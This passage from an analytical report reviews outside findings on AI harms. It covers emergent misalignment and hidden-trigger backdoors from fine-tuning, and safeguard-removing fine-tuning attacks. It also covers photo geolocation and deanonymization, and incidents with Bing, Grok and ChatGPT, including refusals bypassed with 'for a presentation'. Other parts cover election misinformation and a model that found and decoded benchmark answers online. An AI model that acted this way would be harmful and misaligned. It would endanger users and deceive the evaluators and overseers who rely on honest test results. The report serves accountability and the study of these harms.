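That is a problem for the simplest version of the persona account, which predicts bad behaviour everywhere, but less so for a milder version in which the villainous persona appears more readily on some subjects than others. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of groups of up to 20 questions before looking for a trend, so their measure may be much worse at predicting the answer to any one question. The strongest evidence for personas remains OpenAI's experiment, which strengthened and weakened the pattern, though it doesn't establish that the same pattern drives the effect in every model.

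Researchers also disagree about how durable the misalignment is. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI nearly eliminated it in a GPT-4o model with 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. The OpenAI result should be checked for the same length effect.

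### Whether testing before release missed these effects

The hostile answers came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI tested and released. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* said in January 2026 that emergent misalignment was mostly not happening in public models. It would therefore be unfair to fault launch testers for missing it. However, OpenAI also sold the fine-tuning service that made the hostile versions possible, and could have tested what happened when customers used it. The company can run the relevant test by using the service to train a model on various bad files and then questioning the result.

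The developers must already have known in 2025 that fine-tuning could remove safeguards, since two of the three services screened training data for this reason. Murphy and colleagues exposed a failure of that screening. The public record doesn't show whether the companies had tried a similar attack themselves and decided to accept the risk.

Probably nobody had looked for emergent misalignment. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding", and OpenAI's researchers credit his group with the discovery. OpenAI's 13 safety categories could catch some of the worst answers, such as praise for Hitler, but none covers a wish to rule over humans. The model might have passed a test that consisted only of dangerous requests, since it had refused to explain napalm. To find the problem, testers would have had to train the model on code that was merely bad and then ask it harmless questions many times.

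Even then they might have missed milder cases. When Wang and colleagues mixed good training data with bad, the villain pattern grew stronger once 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Betley's group also trained models that misbehaved only when a hidden trigger appeared in the request. An outsider who could read only the answers would have judged both kinds of model fine.

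### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is shutting the service down in stages. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a training job, but customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the base model.

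Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told customers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". That is plausible, but OpenAI had also offered customers few models to fine-tune. Its guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, and the variant described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies a program that grades answers, worked only on o4-mini. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer took o4-mini's scheduled retirement as the first sign that fine-tuning would end, and another commenter regretted the end of "machine learning experimentation" on OpenAI's models. The quoted reasons don't include safety,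 and nothing public shows that the research described here influenced the decision.

The closure and the retirement of older models will put the main experiments out of reach:

| Experiment | Model | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards, Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No, because OpenAI has retired the model |
| Insecure code, Betley's group | GPT-4o | Not from scratch, since OpenAI's guide no longer lists GPT-4o for training; existing copies work until 14 January 2027 |
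| Removing safeguards, Murphy and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Only existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Insecure code and bad advice, Li and colleagues | Open-weight models | Yes |

Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) notes that fine-tuned versions disappear along with the originals. So even researchers who kept their training files can't recreate the models they studied, and nobody else can test those models to check the published results.

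Google still offers fine-tuning of a recent closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced its general availability on 20 November, but the entries for the newer Gemini 4 models don't mention tuning. Amazon was still offering fine-tuning of Claude models to business customers in May, according to Sawers. Evans suspected from the GPT-4o results that larger models might be more prone to emergent misalignment. Outsiders can look for the effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash or in large open-weight models, but no public service lets them test for it in GPT-6.2 Astra.

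## Photo geolocation and other privacy findings

A customer can test photo geolocation just by uploading a picture to a chatbot and asking where it was taken, whereas fine-tuning a model takes a training file and some technical knowledge. Geolocation here means working out the place from what the picture shows, such as plants, road signs or the style of the houses. It doesn't include reading metadata, such as the GPS coordinates that phones often store in the image file.

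People could work out where a photo was taken long before chatbots could. Players of the online game GeoGuessr compete to locate random images from Google Street View, and investigators at Bellingcat, a journalism group, locate news photos. James Hays, now a professor at Georgia Tech, developed the first machine-learning method for the task in 2008. In an article from Georgia Tech (2026), Hays says that general AI models are surprisingly good at it even without being trained for it.

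### How o3 locates a photo

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both can crop and enlarge part of an image, run code or search the web while they reason, and then use the result. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a photo he took from a bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the California coast. It showed a bit of road, a house with a picket fence and some hills.

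1. o3 first wrote that it couldn't see the image, and then described it correctly.
2. It took the poppies, an olive tree and the pastel houses as signs of the central California coast.
3. It wrote a short program to cut out and enlarge a car's number plate, which looked Californian.
4. It continued in this way for more than six minutes, making about 25 crops and comparing each with its earlier observations.
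5. It answered Cambria, which is about 200 miles away, and gave Half Moon Bay–El Granada as its second guess.

Willison had turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, but he later found that o3 had access to his rough location, which may explain the second guess. He then tried photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires with the metadata removed, and still got convincing answers.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Hays and his colleagues had GeoGuessr experts record the reasons for their guesses, then compared these with the models' reasons. The models' reasons were often vague or cited details that weren't in the picture, though the invented details tended to fit the correct country. Hays suspects that a model recognises the place from many clues at once and then looks for evidence to support its guess.

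### The first week

By 17 April, the day after the release, BGR (2025) was reporting a viral trend of people using ChatGPT to work out where photos were taken. TechCrunch compared o3 with GPT-4o, which had been available for almost a year. More often than not, GPT-4o gave the same correct answer and took less time. In at least one case o3 did better, placing a mounted rhino head in a Brooklyn bar when GPT-4o guessed a British pub. The comparison was brief and informal, but it was an early sign that models could locate photos before the trend began.

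The photography site PetaPixel tested ChatGPT on eight of its staff's photos. *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* counts five guesses as correct, although one of those was a mile off, and a photo of an ice hockey match showed a team's name and an airport's sign. Willison (2025) also linked to a contest in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, over five rounds. When Patterson put false GPS coordinates in the image files, o3 detected that they didn't match the scenery.

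People are more likely to post striking successes than failures, so these examples probably made o3 look better than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reviewed many users' tests and found that o3 did well in places that tourists often photograph, such as a trekking trail in Nepal, and badly on ordinary streets.

### Five hundred photos from California

A controlled study, *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), avoids that selection. The researchers took 500 photos with their own iPhones in six parts of California. They sorted most of them into three levels of risk: a recognisable person away from home, a home without such a person, and a person at home. Another 46 showed the location mainly in reflections. The idea for this group came from a case in which a stalker found a Japanese singer's home from a reflection in her eyes.

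The researchers asked 13 models where each photo came from and gave the same task to 268 people recruited online. These people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. The researchers then counted how many photos each placed within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius within which California's privacy law treats a location as precise. The table gives results for a single guess per photo:

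| | Photos answered | Median error when answered | Share of all photos placed within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the precise location about three times as often as the untrained people, but still failed on four photos in five. The models were also less accurate where a precise location would be most dangerous. Their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower for homes than for people in public places, and they placed only 3.5 per cent of the reflection photos within 564 metres.

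Luo and colleagues also devised a risk score, GLARE, which combines how often a model answers with how close its answers are:

GLARE = H + r × log₂(A / (π × d₅₀ × d))

Here r is the share of photos answered, A is the Earth's land area (148 million square kilometres), d₅₀ is the median error and d is the mean error. The logarithm counts how many times an answer halves the area a searcher would have to cover. H, which is at most 1, measures the information in whether the model answers at all. For o3 the two errors are 5.46 and 13.56 km, which leaves about 233 square kilometres to search. Getting there from the whole world takes 19.3 halvings, so the score is 0.7 + 0.808 × 19.3, or about 16.3 bits. The untrained people score 13.1. (The paper multiplies all scores by 100.)

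These scores look more alarming than they should, because about 8.5 of the halvings only narrow the search from the whole world to California. GPT-4o scored only 3.9 bits, which makes it look harmless, but its score is low because it so rarely gave a usable answer. When it did, its median error was the smallest of any model's.

GPT-4o located many more photos when the researchers told it to reason through the visual clues. It answered 74 per cent of the photos it had previously left unanswered, and placed 11.6 per cent of that group within 564 metres. With its earlier successes, that makes about 16 per cent of all the photos, slightly more than o3 located with a plain question. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before o3.

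Tools made o3 more accurate. The API version in the main test had none, so the researchers retried photos it had failed on in ChatGPT, where it could zoom and search. The mean error fell from 169 km to 43 km. Some of that improvement may be luck, since a second try at the worst failures would tend to look better even without tools. A separate test on 50 Street View images from across the United States is fairer because it didn't select for failures. In that test, o3 placed 8 images within 564 metres without tools and 17 with them.

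Photos from California may also be easy for models to locate. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models do better there, and in North America and Western Europe generally, than in less photographed regions.

### Tests on photos from around the world

In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests of how well 20 models could identify where its staff's holiday photos were taken. It used 25 photos, with at least one from every continent, and compared the models with Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest did worse. The model that performed best was o4-mini-high, the setting at which o4-mini reasons longest.

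Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and the 20 photos it had not yet published, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat's article as reprinted by the investigative journalism network GIJN, reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that GPT-5 was considerably worse than o4-mini-high. Most of the older models had at least named the right country for a photo of a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel, but GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose France. OpenAI had by then removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT, so Bellingcat could no longer use it.

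Luo and colleagues found the opposite, with GPT-5 ahead of both o3 and o4-mini. They used the API, set o4-mini to medium reasoning and gave the models no tools, while Bellingcat used the chat product. Twenty photos are also few enough for chance to affect the results. The disagreement leaves both rankings unsettled. Bellingcat's conclusion that geolocation might plateau or get worse was based on one company's product change.

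Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) make more cautious claims about the danger in *Mission: Impossible*. They found that the models' accuracy was often low in absolute terms. Their own system, ETHAN, which makes a model reason step by step, placed 28.7 per cent of photos within a kilometre and won 85.4 per cent of its GeoGuessr games. They took ETHAN's results as a sign of where the technology was heading, not as evidence that it was already accurate for everyone. An early version of the paper came out in 2024, so their caution reflects models older than o3.

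By 2026 the best models were close to expert players on GeoGuessr-style images. Hays and his colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The best model scored 90 per cent and the human team 96 per cent. Georgia Tech's article doesn't say how close a guess had to be to count as correct, so these figures can't be compared with Luo's. *Where or Who?* (2026) warns that rankings of newer systems can reverse because of "photographer leakage", in which a system recognises who took a picture instead of where it was taken.

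### Whether OpenAI had missed it

OpenAI had known about this risk since at least 2023. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), for its first widely available model that could read images, lists geolocation among its privacy tests. The card notes that people could use the ability to find individuals who do not want to be found, but plays down the danger by saying that the model usually could not narrow a location beyond the city.

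OpenAI calls geolocation a privacy concern in the card, so Alan Ritter, one of Hays's colleagues, is a little unfair when he recalls the company saying it wasn't a concern. His stronger complaint is that the model was better at geolocation than OpenAI admitted. The card gives no score, and its example of the task is naming a city, which wouldn't show how often the model could find the street.

Outside researchers had also studied the problem. In 2024, Ritter, Hays and others published work on controlling how much location detail a model reveals. In February 2025, two months before o3, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) tested whether giving models tools made their guesses more accurate. Emily Forlini of PCMag also pointed to GeoSpy, a specialised service that had already raised fears about stalking.

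OpenAI (2025) says in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models can crop images and search the web as they reason, two abilities used in photo geolocation. The company tested whether the models would refuse to identify a person in a photo, and o3 refused every plain request and 95 per cent of the trickier ones. But TechCrunch noted that the card doesn't address location searches. Outside testers looked for unsafe answers involving images, though the card reports only which models they judged safer overall. Privacy was not among the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracked under its release policy.

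OpenAI told reporters that the uses of image reasoning included "identifying locations in emergency response". It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information and added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and that it took action against abuse. OpenAI presented the ability to work out where a photo was taken as a feature, and its reply did not mention any attempt to measure how precisely o3 could do it.

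The most likely explanation for the supposedly missed finding is therefore that OpenAI knew of the risk and accepted it. The public record doesn't show whether the company measured the ability in o3 and left out the result, or relied on its 2023 assessment. Better reasoning explains only part of the change, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did almost as well as o3 in California. o3 also added tools and answered more readily than GPT-4o.

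### Personal details and identities from text

Models can also infer personal details from writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 and other models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the guesses against labels that people had assigned after reading the same comments, so some guesses counted as correct may be wrong about the real user.

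Unlike extracting memorised phone numbers, this can work even if the model never saw the person's data in training, so removing personal information from the training data doesn't prevent it. OpenAI had already warned of something similar in its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which said that people might use the model with outside data to try to identify individuals.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, goes beyond guessing people's attributes to identifying them by name. Co-author Nicholas Carlini works at Anthropic, so the study isn't strictly unaffiliated. The researchers had models pick out identifying details in pseudonymous posts, search for likely matches and compare the best candidates. In one test, they linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Across their tests, the method found up to 68 per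 cent of the true matches while 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of reliability.

To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect. For Hacker News, they used people who had linked their own profiles. They removed the obvious identifiers first, but people who take care to stay anonymous probably reveal less about themselves. At those rates, a search for 1,000 people would identify 680 correctly and attach the wrong name to about 75 accounts, and someone who wanted to expose a critic might not bother to check the match.

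### What skilled people could already do

Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, comparing the new models to an electric whisk: "just the same job done quicker". On this view, the models have created no new danger, because a determined stalker could always study the background of a photo and a good investigator could always work out who was behind an anonymous account.

Higgins was talking about professionals, and the comparison seems right for them. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the expense of expert work used to protect people whom nobody thought worth several hours of it. Staab and colleagues estimated that a model could infer personal attributes at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour and 240 times as fast. Lermen and colleagues put the cost of identifying an account at a few dollars.

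Low cost also lets someone try many photos of the same person. If a model places 15 per cent of photos precisely and each attempt is independent, 20 photos give a 96 per cent chance of at least one precise location. The real chance may be lower because photos of one person often share a setting. The searcher also has to work out which answer is right, though several guesses in the same neighbourhood would help.

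Radu Casapu, the GeoGuessr world champion on the Georgia Tech team, thinks perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the best models. In April 2025, a ChatGPT subscription that included o3 cost $20 a month.

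## Harmful behaviour in consumer chatbots found by users, journalists and campaign groups

A model that can work out where a photo was taken when used through the API can usually do so in a chat app too. Harmful conversation differs more between the two, because it often depends on what the company has built around the model. Besides the system prompt, the model's input may include notes from the user's earlier conversations (memory) and web pages or social media posts the product has just fetched. The company can change any of these without changing the model, and search results change even when the company does nothing.

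Most reports of bad behaviour start with a user who posts a screenshot, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. A genuine screenshot proves that the product can behave this way, but it may leave out the messages that led up to the answer. A journalist who probes a chatbot can publish the whole transcript and try again with different wording, though the published conversation is usually the strangest one. In a structured audit, researchers fix the prompts in advance, count every answer and apply a written definition of failure. This gives a failure rate, but only for the chosen prompts, which may be quite unlike what people normally ask.

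### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, some were posting screenshots in which it insulted or threatened people. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours and published the transcript, in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five turns.

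Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing was running on an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4 never became known for such outbursts in ChatGPT, so Microsoft's own instructions and tuning probably contributed, though the two products may not have used the same version. Testers could have found the problem before launch by holding long, personal conversations, but not by asking a thousand separate questions. Microsoft had also had a warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on one of its support forums about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Sydney was the company's internal name for the Bing chatbot.

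### Grok's posts in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on his social network X, where anyone can tag it in a discussion and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Users spread the posts within hours, and xAI turned off its replies that afternoon.

xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to the code that prepares Grok's input. The change had brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for about 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok imitated extremists when it replied in threads full of them. xAI said the underlying model played no part.

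That explanation fits the timing, since the model had been in use for months without anything on this scale. But it slightly understates the role of Grok's training. Most chatbots would probably not praise Hitler just because they were asked to match a thread's tone, so Grok's training must have made it easier to lead into doing so. Outsiders also had trouble checking the explanation. xAI had published Grok's system prompts since an earlier incident in May, and many people blamed a line in the published version about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line on 8 July, but the instructions it later blamed came from a different part of the system.

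The faulty instructions came after the model's release, so no test at release could have caught this, but testing the updated product on a few hostile threads could have.

Grok 4 came out the day after the antisemitic posts, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison reproduced this by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The product displayed its searches, and one was for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to look up Musk's views. He guessed that the model had learned that Musk owned xAI and used his opinion as a guide to what its own should be.

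xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed the prompt. It also described a related fault: when someone asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler. Testers with only the bare model would have seen neither behaviour, because both depend on search. The searches for Musk were in the product from launch, and anyone at xAI who asked it a few political questions and read the search log could have noticed them. The surname answer would have been much harder to anticipate, since the jokes were only a day old when Grok 4 came out.

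### Grok's images of real people

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering photos with Grok. Users found they could reply to someone's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. Musk joined in at first, reposting such images of himself and of Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

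Outsiders can seldom count how often a chatbot misbehaves, because its conversations are private. Grok's images were public posts, so two groups could estimate both the number of sexualised images and the total:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| Images posted by Grok | More than 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
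| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The estimates are closer than the percentages suggest. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate that counts only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated almost two million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

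CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images, found that 12,995 (65 per cent) were sexualised, and scaled the result up to the total (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). In a sample that large, chance would move the percentage by less than one point either way. The group also estimated that 23,000 of all the images showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). That estimate is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and allowing for chance gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

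Classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and a larger sample doesn't correct a classifier that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 is also hard. Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Three million is therefore not the number of victims. Still, the two estimates for images of women are close enough that the scale isn't in serious doubt.

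X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers against undressing people on 14 January. Engadget noted that the standalone Grok app could reportedly still undress people. Several countries banned Grok, according to a wire story carried by LexisNexis. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block it, and both later restored access. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission and California's attorney general began their own that month.

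A tester with a photo of a willing colleague could have found this behaviour in a minute. It is hard to believe that nobody at xAI knew, especially as reporters had shown in August 2025 that the company's video tool would undress celebrities. Musk's reposts suggest that the company saw such edits as a selling point, at least for adults. The volume would have been harder to predict from testing, because the image tool was inside a social network, where each public reply showed other users what to ask for.

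### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one interested in alcohol and drugs. For each, they worked through a list of 20 prompts in a recorded conversation of up to two hours, and also took up some of the chatbot's suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, they could get round the refusal by saying the request was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". It gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, and the worst included suicide notes addressed to the suicidal girl's family.

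The researchers also sent each prompt 20 times through the API to the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 answers (53 per cent) harmful. This became the headline figure, but some coverage attributed it to the wrong test. Education Week (2025), for example, described the 1,200 answers as responses to the fake teenagers. The API requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts, and hardly any of the prompts mention an age, so the figure mostly measures how often GPT-4o gave harmful answers to a person of unknown age.

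Repeating the prompts also added less information than the total of 1,200 suggests. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts produced all 638 harmful answers, and 89 per cent of the 720 replies to those prompts were harmful. The other 24 prompts produced none in 480 replies. So whether an answer was harmful depended almost entirely on the prompt. If the 60 prompts were a random selection of risky questions, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,200 independent answers. But CCDH wrote the prompts itself, to reflect what vulnerable teenagers are known to look for. Including more questions like "What are the best foods for overcoming stress instantly?", which is on the list, would have lowered the figure.

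CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, so a reply that contained a warning could still count. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements. These checks guard against careless labelling, but they don't test the definition, which the whole team shared. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Their article, carried by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), reports that the chatbot typically warned the user and then gave a detailed, personal plan anyway. Some readers might excuse a few of the borderline answers, but not the chatbot's writing a suicide note for a child.

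CCDH campaigns for regulation of AI companies, and its conclusions go further than its data. It calls the failures "deliberately designed features", but no set of answers could show that they were deliberate. It did publish its prompts and method, and it reported that the API produced a harmful answer at least once to 60 per cent of the prompts, compared with 75 per cent in the accounts. CCDH suspects that ChatGPT's system prompt makes the model more compliant. That may be right, but the account conversations also included earlier messages and second attempts after refusals, so the comparison can't isolate the system prompt's effect.

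OpenAI could have found most of this before release by testing the model alone, since many of the harmful answers also came through the API. Its Model Spec already prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. ChatGPT also answered after being given a date of birth showing that the user was 13, a failure that could be found only by testing the product. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had tested for either failure.

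### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using the exact wording of common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

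In a sample from October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote contained at least one wrong or outdated statement. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Questions asked in Spanish got no usable answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

When NPR reported the results in November, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic says it wants Claude to point people to reliable, up-to-date resources when needed, and some of the ways of doing that exist only in the chat product. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a pop-up that Anthropic tried out in early 2024, which sent people with election questions to a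 nonpartisan voting site. The company explained that it didn't train the model often enough to provide real-time election information. Answers collected through the API would not include such a pop-up, and unless the tester turns on web search, the model has to answer from memory.

Ordinary voters use the chat product. On Election Day more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the chat product corrects errors that appear through the API, the API result exaggerates the danger to voters. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards made little difference. Publishing Claude's error rate separately for each route would be the best way to settle the matter. The dispute affects Claude's ranking much more than the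 overall finding. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, leaving Claude out would lower the overall rate only from 14 to about 11 per cent.

The choice of what to count makes a larger difference, as a comparison with a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI shows. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives its figures for four chatbots:

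| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions | Could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |
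| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

A campaigner could truthfully quote a figure from either end of this table. The most useful figure for a voter is probably 5.9 per cent, because it excludes mistakes that wouldn't affect anyone's vote.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Search autocomplete is a better source of questions than a researcher's imagination, but people may explain much more to a chatbot than they type into a search engine. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on ten states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Testing those states is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are across the country. Innovating for the Public Good also asked about lines of attack on Democratic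 candidates but has not described a matching set for Republicans, so any comparison between the parties needs care. The questions about how to vote are unaffected.

Answers also change during a campaign, so an audit soon goes out of date. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 presidential election, which found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time. When Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent".

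Before launch, a developer can test whether a model answering election questions warns that its information may be out of date or confidently states last year's deadline. It can't test answers about rules that a state hasn't adopted yet. Anthropic's election tests for two of its 2026 models instead examined whether the models could run influence campaigns by themselves. A model that refuses to run such a campaign can still give a voter the wrong election date.

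Some errors begin outside the AI company. On 20 October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its surveys. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the invented numbers in 869 of the answers it had already collected. The chatbots had mostly taken them from websites that compile polls. Copilot repeated them 298 times and Gemini 13 times. The polls also fooled human editors, including some at The New York Times. Wedgewood published its first poll in June, so nobody could have tested a model released that spring for this error before launch.

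## Independent measurement of what models can do and how agents behave

An audit of voting advice records how chatbots answer ordinary questions. It measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do without special prompting. Other tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when testers give it every possible help. A model may rarely use a capability it has. For example, any chatbot could write an insulting letter, but few do so unless someone asks.

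A capability test should push the model as hard as possible, with good prompts, tools and many attempts, but a propensity test should avoid pushing because a hint can produce the behaviour the tester is trying to count. METR's MALT (2025), a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks, separates runs in which agents misbehaved without being asked from runs in which METR prompted them to. The prompted runs are useful for checking whether a monitor catches cheating, but they can't show how often agents cheat by themselves.

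### Scores that are too low or too high

An outsider's capability score is normally a lower bound, because poor prompts, missing tools, a small budget or an active safeguard can hide an ability but can't help a model solve a problem that is beyond it. Budget alone can have a large effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into one index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on it at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

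Safeguards have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled them when it tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't apply to public use. A customer running the same test might get a lower score from the same model. A low outside score, such as Epoch AI's for o3, therefore doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated.

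The lower bound holds only if the model solved the problems. If the questions and answers were in its training data, it may have memorised them. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the questions in a 1,000-question test but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It will get those 200 right, plus about 320 of the other 800, and score about 52 per cent.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to unpublished questions "to prevent gaming", and by late October tests with private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of its index. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. Testers also have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the company not to train on them.

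Agents with internet access can also find the answers during the test, which NIST calls solution contamination. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. This takes considerable skill, but the benchmark was meant to measure something else. NIST had people confirm the cheating it found in old test records, but warns that it may have missed some.

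### What a hundred clean runs prove

A propensity test often finds no sign of the behaviour, and the tester then has to work out how common it could still be. If the behaviour is absent from n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

An agent that never cheated in 100 test runs could still cheat about 3 per cent of the time. The exact upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is 2.95 per cent, which is the rate p at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, a business that gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks might get nearly 300 dishonest results. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test.

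### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis uses one set of factual questions on a broad range of topics, AA-Omniscience, to measure both a capability and a propensity. Accuracy, the capability, is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" measures the propensity to guess, as the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

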